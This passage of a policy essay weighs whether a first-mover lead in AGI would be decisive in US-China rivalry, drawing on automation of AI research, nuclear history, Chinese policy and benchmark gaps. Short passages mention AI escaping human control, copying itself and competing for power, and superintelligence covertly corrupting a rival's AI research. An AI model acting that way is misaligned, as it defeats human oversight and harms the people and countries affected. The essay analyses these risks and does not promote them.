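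Other laboratories report less automation, or attribute their progress to something else. OpenAI's progress on the first stage of training accelerated steeply in 2026, but the company credited this only partly to automation, alongside long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still thinks that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google states in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

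So the evidence supports a pace near the one in the table's first column, at one company, with people still in charge of the research. That is a large change in a single year and supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but it is well short of the tenfold pace his comparison with the Gulf War depends on.

### Why ideas are hard to keep

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, less than outsiders had generally estimated. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

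If algorithms matter that much, an automated researcher can speed up progress without waiting for a new chip factory. But a rival can also copy an algorithm more easily than a factory. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable one, with its weights, four months later, so being first gave OpenAI only a short lead. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry, found it in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models.

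Followers also benefit because reaching an existing level of capability takes less compute every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match a given model about 15 months after the leader built it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year, by tracking the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far. That would cut the wait to between 7 and 10 months. The higher estimates depend heavily on a few inefficiently trained models, which made the next models to match them look like bigger advances than they were.

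Even at the slower rate, it is hard for the leader to keep a particular capability to itself. But a follower won't necessarily overtake, because the leader keeps improving while the follower catches up with last year's model.

Anthropic evidently thinks secrecy can preserve some of its lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right, a laboratory's speed depends partly on knowledge its competitors do not yet have.

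OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026 even though, as it acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Pachocki thought it was more urgent for laboratories to agree on common limits. Such agreements need some of the openness that a first mover would want to avoid.

Stolen weights would shorten the delay even more than published ideas, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing them. A follower that steals an automated researcher also gets the acceleration it brings, but still needs chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower can run about a tenth as many copies and will find fewer improvements. Copying therefore caps the gap at the levels in the table only if the follower can also use what it has copied. The leader's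 advantage in chips is the strongest reason to think that it could stay ahead after its secrets leak, and that advantage does not depend on a head start in inventing AGI.

### Turning better AI into power

A research lead equal to 18 or 31 months of progress at the old pace doesn't weaken a country's rivals until the country does something with its better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine capability levels as rungs on a ladder. Supporters of racing seem to assume that some rung gives whoever reaches it power over everyone on the rung below. But dominance might require being on rung 30 while the rival is on rung 15. In that case, a country could win every stage of the race by a small margin without ever being able to dictate to others.

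The fastest way to turn better AI into military power would probably be a new weapon that consists mainly of software. In a 2025 RAND paper on AGI and national security, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd called such possibilities "wonder weapons" and gave as one example a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. Such an attack needs no new factories, and Pachocki says that OpenAI's recent models have already shown transformative abilities in cybersecurity. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair the flaws it would exploit, and governments can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. Relying on an untested cyberattack to disarm a nuclear power would be an enormous risk.

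Mitre and Predd also warn that breakthroughs have seldom had immediate, decisive effects on the military balance, with nuclear weapons a rare exception. An armed force's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than being first to invent it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a similar view after studying earlier general-purpose technologies, especially electricity. Military strength depends on manufacturing the most important weapons, such as drones, in large numbers. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, so a country could have brilliant weapon designs for years before it had many of the weapons.

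Ding makes the economic version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the economy mattered more to the rise of powerful countries than inventing new technologies or dominating new industries, which many accounts emphasise. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. American firms had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use them.

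A late start can matter less than slow adoption. Suppose country A gets a technology in year 0 and takes ten years to bring it into half of its firms, while country B gets it a year later and takes six. B reaches the halfway point in year 7, three years before A. The first-mover argument holds only if the inventor also adopts quickly, or if AGI is an exception to the pattern.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case against exceptions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as fast as people and institutions change. Hospitals and armies are slow, with good reason, to rely on a system that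 is occasionally and unpredictably wrong.

Aschenbrenner answers that AGI would behave more like a new employee than like a dynamo. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI worker could learn how a firm already operates and soon start work. This has partly happened at the AI laboratories. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Few organisations adopt AI faster than the companies that make it, because their staff build the tools, work entirely on computers and need nobody's permission to use them.

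The slow spread of electricity is therefore weak evidence that AI research will stay slow, but much better evidence that power stations, shipyards and armies will change slowly. Engineers have to wait for concrete to set and for missiles to pass their flight tests, and intelligence can shorten those waits only so far. So the diffusion argument weakens the later steps of the chain, where AI has to change industry and armies, more than the early ones, where it speeds up research.

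### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it first tested one, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. It did not use this four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. The monopoly also did not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that summer, which the Americans and British answered by flying in food and coal.

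American leaders had several reasons for restraint. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea, and many others recoiled from killing huge numbers of people to stop something that might happen later.

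The US government also misjudged how long its lead would last. In the summer of 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Manhattan Project, had given the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first device closely followed the American design. A leader that plans to use its advantage before its rival catches up has to know roughly how long it has.

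The nuclear monopoly still strengthened the United States' position, although it did not allow Washington to give other countries orders. It probably made the Soviet Union more careful, and it reassured Western European governments while they formed an alliance with the United States. Historians disagree about how much of either effect to credit to the bomb.

Those who believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage reply that it would differ from the atomic bomb. A bomb can only destroy things, so a threat to use one over anything less than national survival is hard to believe. Superintelligence might give its owner options that kill far fewer people, such as quietly corrupting a rival's AI research, taking over its communications or offering its officials a deal they would prefer to resisting. It could also keep widening its owner's lead by designing better versions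 of itself, which a bomb cannot do. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding submarines that are now hidden.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the nuclear case in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested that we can infer little from the restraint of human governments, which are cautious, divided and reluctant to gamble everything, about how a superintelligent agent would behave with the same power. This may be correct, but it supports racing less than it seems to, because human caution and division would still apply if the government directed the ASI. They would stop applying only if the ASI were making the decisions, and then the country that built it would not obviously have won.

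Nuclear deterrence is also hard to overcome, even for a much cleverer opponent. China had about 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025. To dictate terms to China, the United States would need to be confident of disabling or intercepting nearly all of them, because a few that got through could destroy several cities. It could not rehearse the whole operation without warning China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that AI may make hidden weapons easier to find, and that a nuclear power could be frightened into acting early if it merely believed its rival had this ability. China might therefore become more dangerous well before an American lead left it helpless.

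### A useful, large or decisive lead

The version of the first-mover claim with good evidence behind it is that a lead in AI is useful. A country with better AI than its rivals can find software flaws sooner, do more research with the same number of scientists, and decide which allies get access. These benefits are worth considerable money and effort even if a rival has them a year later. They are also ordinary benefits of technological leadership, which countries have usually pursued without a Manhattan Project.

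A large lead is plausible if AI research keeps accelerating, the leader keeps its methods secret for longer than OpenAI kept reasoning models to itself, and the follower is short of compute or slow to automate its own research. METR's findings make continued acceleration much more likely than it looked at the start of 2026. The other two conditions depend more on security and chips than on who reaches AGI first.

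The idea that a lead in AGI would be decisive remains a hypothesis. The social scientist Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) objects in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI stretch into an undefined future, so they are nearly impossible to check now. This objection no longer holds for the claim that AI speeds up AI research, because METR and Epoch have begun to measure it. It still applies to the claim that a few months' lead would let one nuclear power impose its will on another, because nobody has measured anything close to that. The one historical monopoly that looks comparable, the US monopoly on nuclear weapons, ended after four years when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

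The hypothesis could still be true of ASI. A fast enough intelligence explosion might give the leader decades' worth of progress in a few months, and experience with electricity or atomic bombs would then be a poor guide. But, as Katzke and Futerman argue, the risk of losing control is also highest in that scenario.

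## Whether China is pursuing the same goal

The argument for a national AGI programme depends on there being a rival that wants AGI. Americans who say that China is racing, as Jacob Helberg did in 2024, may mean the Communist Party leadership, which sets national priorities; the ministries and armed forces, which spend public money; or the companies, which build most of the country's advanced models. The heads of several companies say openly that they want AGI, while Party leaders talk mostly about productivity, self-reliance and control.

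### The Party leadership

At his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a whole-of-nation effort to clear the obstacles to Chinese technology. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told them to fit AI into existing industries. On a February visit to a technology park outside Beijing, he told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to a New York Times report that the Greek news site Enikos summarised.

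Xi gave a longer account of his views in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for open-source development, wider use of AI in industry, and laws and warning systems to keep AI "always under human control". None of his four proposals mentions AGI. The speech is weak evidence about secret intentions, because he was addressing foreign governments and offering developing countries 5,000 training places, and a leader would be unlikely to announce a bid for dominance on that occasion. His instructions to his own ministers are better evidence, and they were also about industry.

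Other officials put more weight on rivalry. In a September 2026 article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's competition with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). His main worry, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours, collect secrets and weaken the Party's hold on power. A government with these fears wants strong AI of its own, but it has reason to distrust any system it might not control.

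Chinese officials have heard the argument that AI could escape control. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with people for power. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for slowing down. Still, the article makes it harder to argue that Beijing is ignoring AGI only because nobody there has thought about it.

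### The ministries and the armed forces

China's ministries and local governments spend heavily on AI and spread the money widely. Enikos reports that economists estimate state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Beijing's city government gives companies in the park that Xi visited free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. Luong writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. According to Chan, robots and other "embodied AI" are a key target of the central government's $138 billion venture fund.

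This is a lot of public money, but very little of the spending resembles a single crash effort. Luong cites a report that data centres in the three subsidised regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity. RAND found that the state also allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently. A government rushing to train one very large model would presumably concentrate its scarce chips in a few places.

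The armed forces want AI for more specific jobs. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the current Five-Year Plan gives priority to what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous and unmanned systems. China does not publish what it spends on this, but in 2021 CSET estimated from purchasing records that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Target recognition and drone swarms are useful to an army without AGI, so these purchases are weak evidence of whether the PLA wants AGI as well.

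### The companies

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was now certain and that the ultimate goal was ASI. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to set up a long-term organisation in China to pursue AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. He also thinks China's advantage may lie in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

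Several companies now want AI that improves itself, the step that first-mover arguments depend on. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would spend two years on self-improving systems, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". Mint reports that he also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI makes decisions.

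These companies spend most visibly on data centres, cloud services and models for paying customers. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, and it would have commercial reasons to do so even if AGI proved impossible. Talking about AGI helps Chinese companies recruit researchers and attract investors, as it does for companies in California. But Liang talked about AGI when DeepSeek had no outside investors, so he, at least, was probably sincere.

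jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". They expect human-level AI, in other words, but don't take seriously the idea of something far beyond it. Wu is an exception, at least in what he says. If the impression is right, it matters a good deal, because the case for a decisive advantage relies on ASI. A company that expects AGI to be a very valuable product will try hard to build it without thinking that whoever is six months ahead will rule the world.

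### The state's plans from 2017 to 2026

The 2017 plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Luong notes that the planners wanted AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, public administration and the military.

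China's AI-related industries were worth more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*. Although officials may have changed what they count since 2017, China appears to have met its main numerical target for 2030 five years early and without AGI, so the target can't have been a disguised deadline for building AGI.

The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 focuses on AI adoption. Its main targets, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Nation reports that adoption in major industries had already passed 80% by July 2026. Such fast progress suggests that the measure is loose, since a factory with one chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its inspections. In any case, a country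 could reach 90% with today's models.

In March 2026, the National People's Congress adopted a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "explore" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that making current models bigger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

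The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The post concludes that the planners probably do not understand what AGI would mean. They may equally have understood it and found it too speculative to plan around. They devoted a full section to technological self-reliance and called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it, particularly in semiconductors.

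A commenter on the same post argued that the phrase still matters, because Five-Year Plans set priorities that usually affect officials' promotions. This is a fair point about the plan as a whole, but an official can easily report how many local factories use AI and would struggle to show that he had explored a path to AGI. The promotion system therefore probably favours adoption.

### What "general AI" means

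Trivium's "AGI" is a translation of 通用人工智能, which combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose"), 人工 ("artificial") and 智能 ("intelligence"). In English, "artificial general intelligence" suggests a human sort of general intelligence, made artificially. The Chinese term can also be read as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Luong, following earlier research by CSET, treats the official term as "general AI", meaning broadly capable systems that may, but need not, match people in some or all areas.

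The difference is large in practice. A company that wants general AI, in the sense of a single model that can handle customer service, translation and stock control, can already buy it. Chinese translators often use the same phrase for what the European Union's AI Act calls "general-purpose AI", which refers to models already on sale.

The Party's Politburo had already used the phrase in April 2023, when it called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. ChatGPT was then five months old, and the Politburo may have meant only systems like it. If the phrase is translated as AGI, the statement can be read as a Chinese commitment to human-level AI three years before the Five-Year Plan.

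Despite the ambiguity, officials may still mean something ambitious. Chinese researchers use the same phrase for human-level AI, along with the English letters "AGI". Planners who promise to "explore development paths" also seem to mean something that does not exist yet, rather than the chatbots that millions of people were already using when the plan came out. They most likely want AI more general than today's and have not decided how general it needs to be.

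### The case that China is running a different race

In *Two Loops*, the Commission's staff paper of March 2026, Luong argues that China and the United States have different theories of how to lead in AI. American laboratories concentrate on the most powerful models, while China hopes to win through wide adoption and constant improvement, which she describes as two feedback loops.

In one feedback loop, a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and the laboratory and its rivals learn from the results. Chinese developers had released 32 open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025. The other loop comes from using AI in the physical economy. A factory in Guangdong checks products with AI and high-definition cameras, which has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves over 1 million yuan a year. The cameras also produce data that competitors cannot download from the internet,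 and developers can use such data to train better models for factories.

Luong bases this on policy documents, subsidies, prices and download figures, which are good evidence of what China is doing but weaker evidence of why. She leaves open whether the strategy reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Still, her paper is awkward for supporters of the Commission's 2024 recommendation, because a member of the Commission's own staff had looked closely at Chinese AI policy and found a race for adoption.

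In his April testimony, Chan argued that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. He cited the purposes of the 2017 plan and AI Plus, and how much of the industry's work goes into cheap models, adoption and robots. Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan accepted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but did not think they represented the whole industry.

Chan made the same argument in a Brookings article in March, so that article should not count as a second opinion. He also co-wrote the RAND study that contrasts Washington's talk of a race to AGI with Beijing's attention to industrial uses. Other analysts have reached a similar view independently. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the Five-Year Plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritises practical applications over an exclusive focus on the frontier.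 However, all of these analysts rely heavily on the same published plans, so their agreement would be weak evidence if the plans were misleading.

### The case that China wants AGI too

Chinese policymakers do not have to make AGI a national goal if their companies are already pursuing it. American policy is similar, since the White House's 2025 action plan contained no crash programme for AGI either. Beijing can also push companies harder when it wants to. Mint reports that Chinese officials were alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, and pressed domestic companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had. The government wanted its own version of a dangerous American capability within months, which is racing in the ordinary sense, though for a particular capability rather than AGI.

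Some Chinese scientists want to go further. In March 2023, Zhu Song-Chun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed to a political advisory body that China give general AI the importance it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", its programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. This was twenty months before the Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI to Congress. The Chinese government has not publicly adopted Zhu's proposal, but CSET says the state supports several routes to AGI, including approaches modelled on the brain. CSET's researchers also produced the analysis of the Chinese term that Luong cites, so they evidently think China can use a vague official term and still have an ambitious research programme.

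China's leaders could also have decided to pursue AGI without saying so in their published plans. In January 1955, Mao and other Party leaders decided to build an atomic bomb, and the Chinese public heard of it only after the first test in October 1964. Leaders who wanted to reach AGI first would have good reason to keep talking about using AI in hospitals and factories. But almost nothing could count against this argument if silence about AGI is treated as evidence of a secret programme and talk about AGI as evidence of an open one.

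The shortage of chips is a stronger reason for doubt. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, but American restrictions on advanced chips. Without enough chips for the largest models, a laboratory will naturally work on efficiency and a government will talk about adoption. If the shortage explains China's present course, its priorities could change quickly once Huawei and other domestic suppliers can make enough chips.

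China's response when it can get more chips helps separate preference from necessity. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes President Trump as saying in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Washington had allowed them to import, because "they want to develop their own". If he was right, China gave up computing power in the short term to build its own chip industry. That would be foolish if it expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years, but a government that expected a contest lasting decades might well do it, and could still want AGI eventually.

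### How one could tell

A secret effort to build AGI would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and its leaders would probably want to keep the results secret. Any of these could reveal the effort.

A state programme would have to take chips from other buyers. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, according to Chan, and large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance want many of them. If the state diverted a third of these chips to an unnamed customer, those companies would notice and probably complain. No such diversion has come to light. China's refusal of H200s points towards self-reliance, but a government running a secret project might also refuse them for fear that American agencies know of weaknesses in the hardware.

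Data centres are hard to hide from satellites. A programme with 200,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would need 300 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. American spy planes and satellites photographed China's nuclear plants and test site before the country's first nuclear test in 1964. But a photograph of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing, and the state could spread the work over several sites or use a company's existing buildings. Satellites are therefore more useful for estimating how large a secret programme could be than for ruling one out.

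The known state projects are less secretive than that. In December 2025 China launched an AI system for scientific research on its national supercomputing network, which connects more than 30 computing centres. The government announced the system publicly, and it resembles the American Genesis Mission. The Kazakh news agency Kazinform reports that the system plans and runs its own simulations in fields such as materials science and biotechnology.

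The evidence on travel is more worrying. By May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring some leading AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies to get approval before going abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the agencies chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. In September they extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). That month China also introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

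China already restricted its nuclear scientists in a similar way, so the state plainly regards AI researchers as strategic assets. But a simpler explanation than a hidden AGI project is that officials wanted to stop more technology and talent from leaving. They were angry that Meta had bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore, and they made Meta undo the deal. The researchers also still work at the companies that employed them. In a secret programme, some of the best would probably stop publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing.

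Chinese laboratories are still releasing leading models openly. Zhou Li's survey of the industry, written for a Chinese reading club and published in September 2026, lists three from that summer: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All three companies released the full weights. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities, so Z.ai gave foreigners a model with abilities that had alarmed Beijing when an American company had them. A state that saw its best models as decisive weapons would hardly have allowed that. However, companies can keep a stronger model back, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its large Qwen3-Max.

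The lack of public evidence that China has a secret state programme to build AGI is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders would have noticed one. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that such a programme exists, and thinks outsiders would have had a 50% chance of noticing it by now. In 100 such cases, there would be 20 programmes, 10 of them still hidden. Outsiders would have noticed nothing in those 10 cases and in the 80 without a programme, so her estimate should fall to 10 in 90, or about 11%. If she thought outsiders had only a 10% chance of noticing, her estimate should fall only to about 18%. How much the lack of evidence should reassure her therefore depends on how large a secret programme would have to be, because a project big enough to overtake the American laboratories would be much harder to hide than a team of two hundred researchers studying the question.

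On the evidence available in December 2026, China probably has no large-scale project of this kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find that China has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The travel limits have moved China some way towards such controls, but the open release of its leading models is strong evidence against a policy of secrecy.

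### How an American programme could create its rival

Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold. If Congress announced a national programme to reach AGI before China, Chinese scientists who already want a crash programme, as Zhu does, could tell their leaders that the American government believes AGI will bring dominance and is paying to get it. Xi has said that concentrating resources is one of China's strengths, and he has the authority to do it. If he agreed to a Chinese programme, American officials would cite it as proof that they were right to start theirs.

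Something similar has already happened with chips. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading in every major part of it by 2030. But Chan argues that American controls, first on Huawei and chip-making machines and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, turned this into an urgent national effort, which he calls "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic suppliers had 41% in 2025. So China has shown that it will start a crash programme under American pressure. The parallel is imperfect, because the controls took away something that Chinese companies were buying. An American AGI programme would take nothing from them directly, though its stated purpose would be more threatening.

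China's AI system for science appeared on 23 December 2025, a month after Trump announced the Genesis Mission. Connecting 30 computing centres and building such a system takes more than a month, so the American announcement affected, at most, when and how China presented work that was already under way.

Supporters of a national programme can reply that China will respond to American progress whoever pays for it. Beijing reacted to Mythos, a private company's product. If China will follow every American advance regardless, the United States gains little by holding back. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks Beijing would ignore AGI if Washington stopped talking about it.

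A programme would not necessarily leave the United States further ahead. If federal money brought American AGI forward by six months and the Chinese response brought China's forward by eight, the American lead would shrink by two months. The outcome would depend partly on how Congress described the programme. Contracts for power stations and data centres look like industrial policy, which China practises itself, and they give Chinese advocates of a crash programme a much weaker argument than a declared national goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

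## How large the American lead is

Losing two months to a Chinese crash programme would matter a great deal if the American lead were three months, but hardly at all if it were two years. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to two years. Some compare test scores, some count how many months Chinese models take to match earlier American ones, and some compare spending and chips.

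### Gaps in scores

The smallest estimates of the American lead come from comparing models' scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

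Stanford's 2.7% figure is the gap between ratings on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players, so only the difference in points matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. For ratings near 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. Many users ask ordinary questions that both models answer well.

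Bloomberg's figure compares two models on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A small gap in scores can reflect a large difference in ability when both models answer most of the questions correctly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, uses a scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Suppose an American model is 400 points ahead of a Chinese one. If the Chinese model scores 95% on an easy test, its odds are 19 to 1, so the American model's are 190 to 1 and it scores 99.5%, a gap of less than 5 points. If the Chinese model scores 30% on a harder test, the same calculation gives the American model 81%, a gap of 51 points.

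Real models show the same pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model released in June with several American ones, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
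| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

Across all its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A reader who saw only the first two rows might think China had caught up. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, so developers cannot train their models on it.

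Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is suited to models from a particular era. As the leading models approach full marks on an old test, the models behind them will seem to catch up even if the leaders are pulling ahead on harder work.

Rankings also change quickly with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on that index and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.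 That is a gap of 28%, compared with Bloomberg's figure of 3% a month earlier. New American models explain part of the difference, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its mix of tests.

### Months of delay

The American lead is easier to interpret when measured in months. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index that accounts for their difficulty, then compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

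Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee in April that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cited only an Epoch article of 2 January for this figure. The article's figure was an average over three years, so it was weak evidence of where China stood that April.

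Newer tests gave similar results until July. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and many Americans concluded that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects suggested a more cautious three to five months.

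K3's abilities were very uneven. According to The Decoder, it scored about 39% on the hardest expert-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models scored close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that K3 could not turn any of 41 known flaws in browser software into full control of the program, while the best models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

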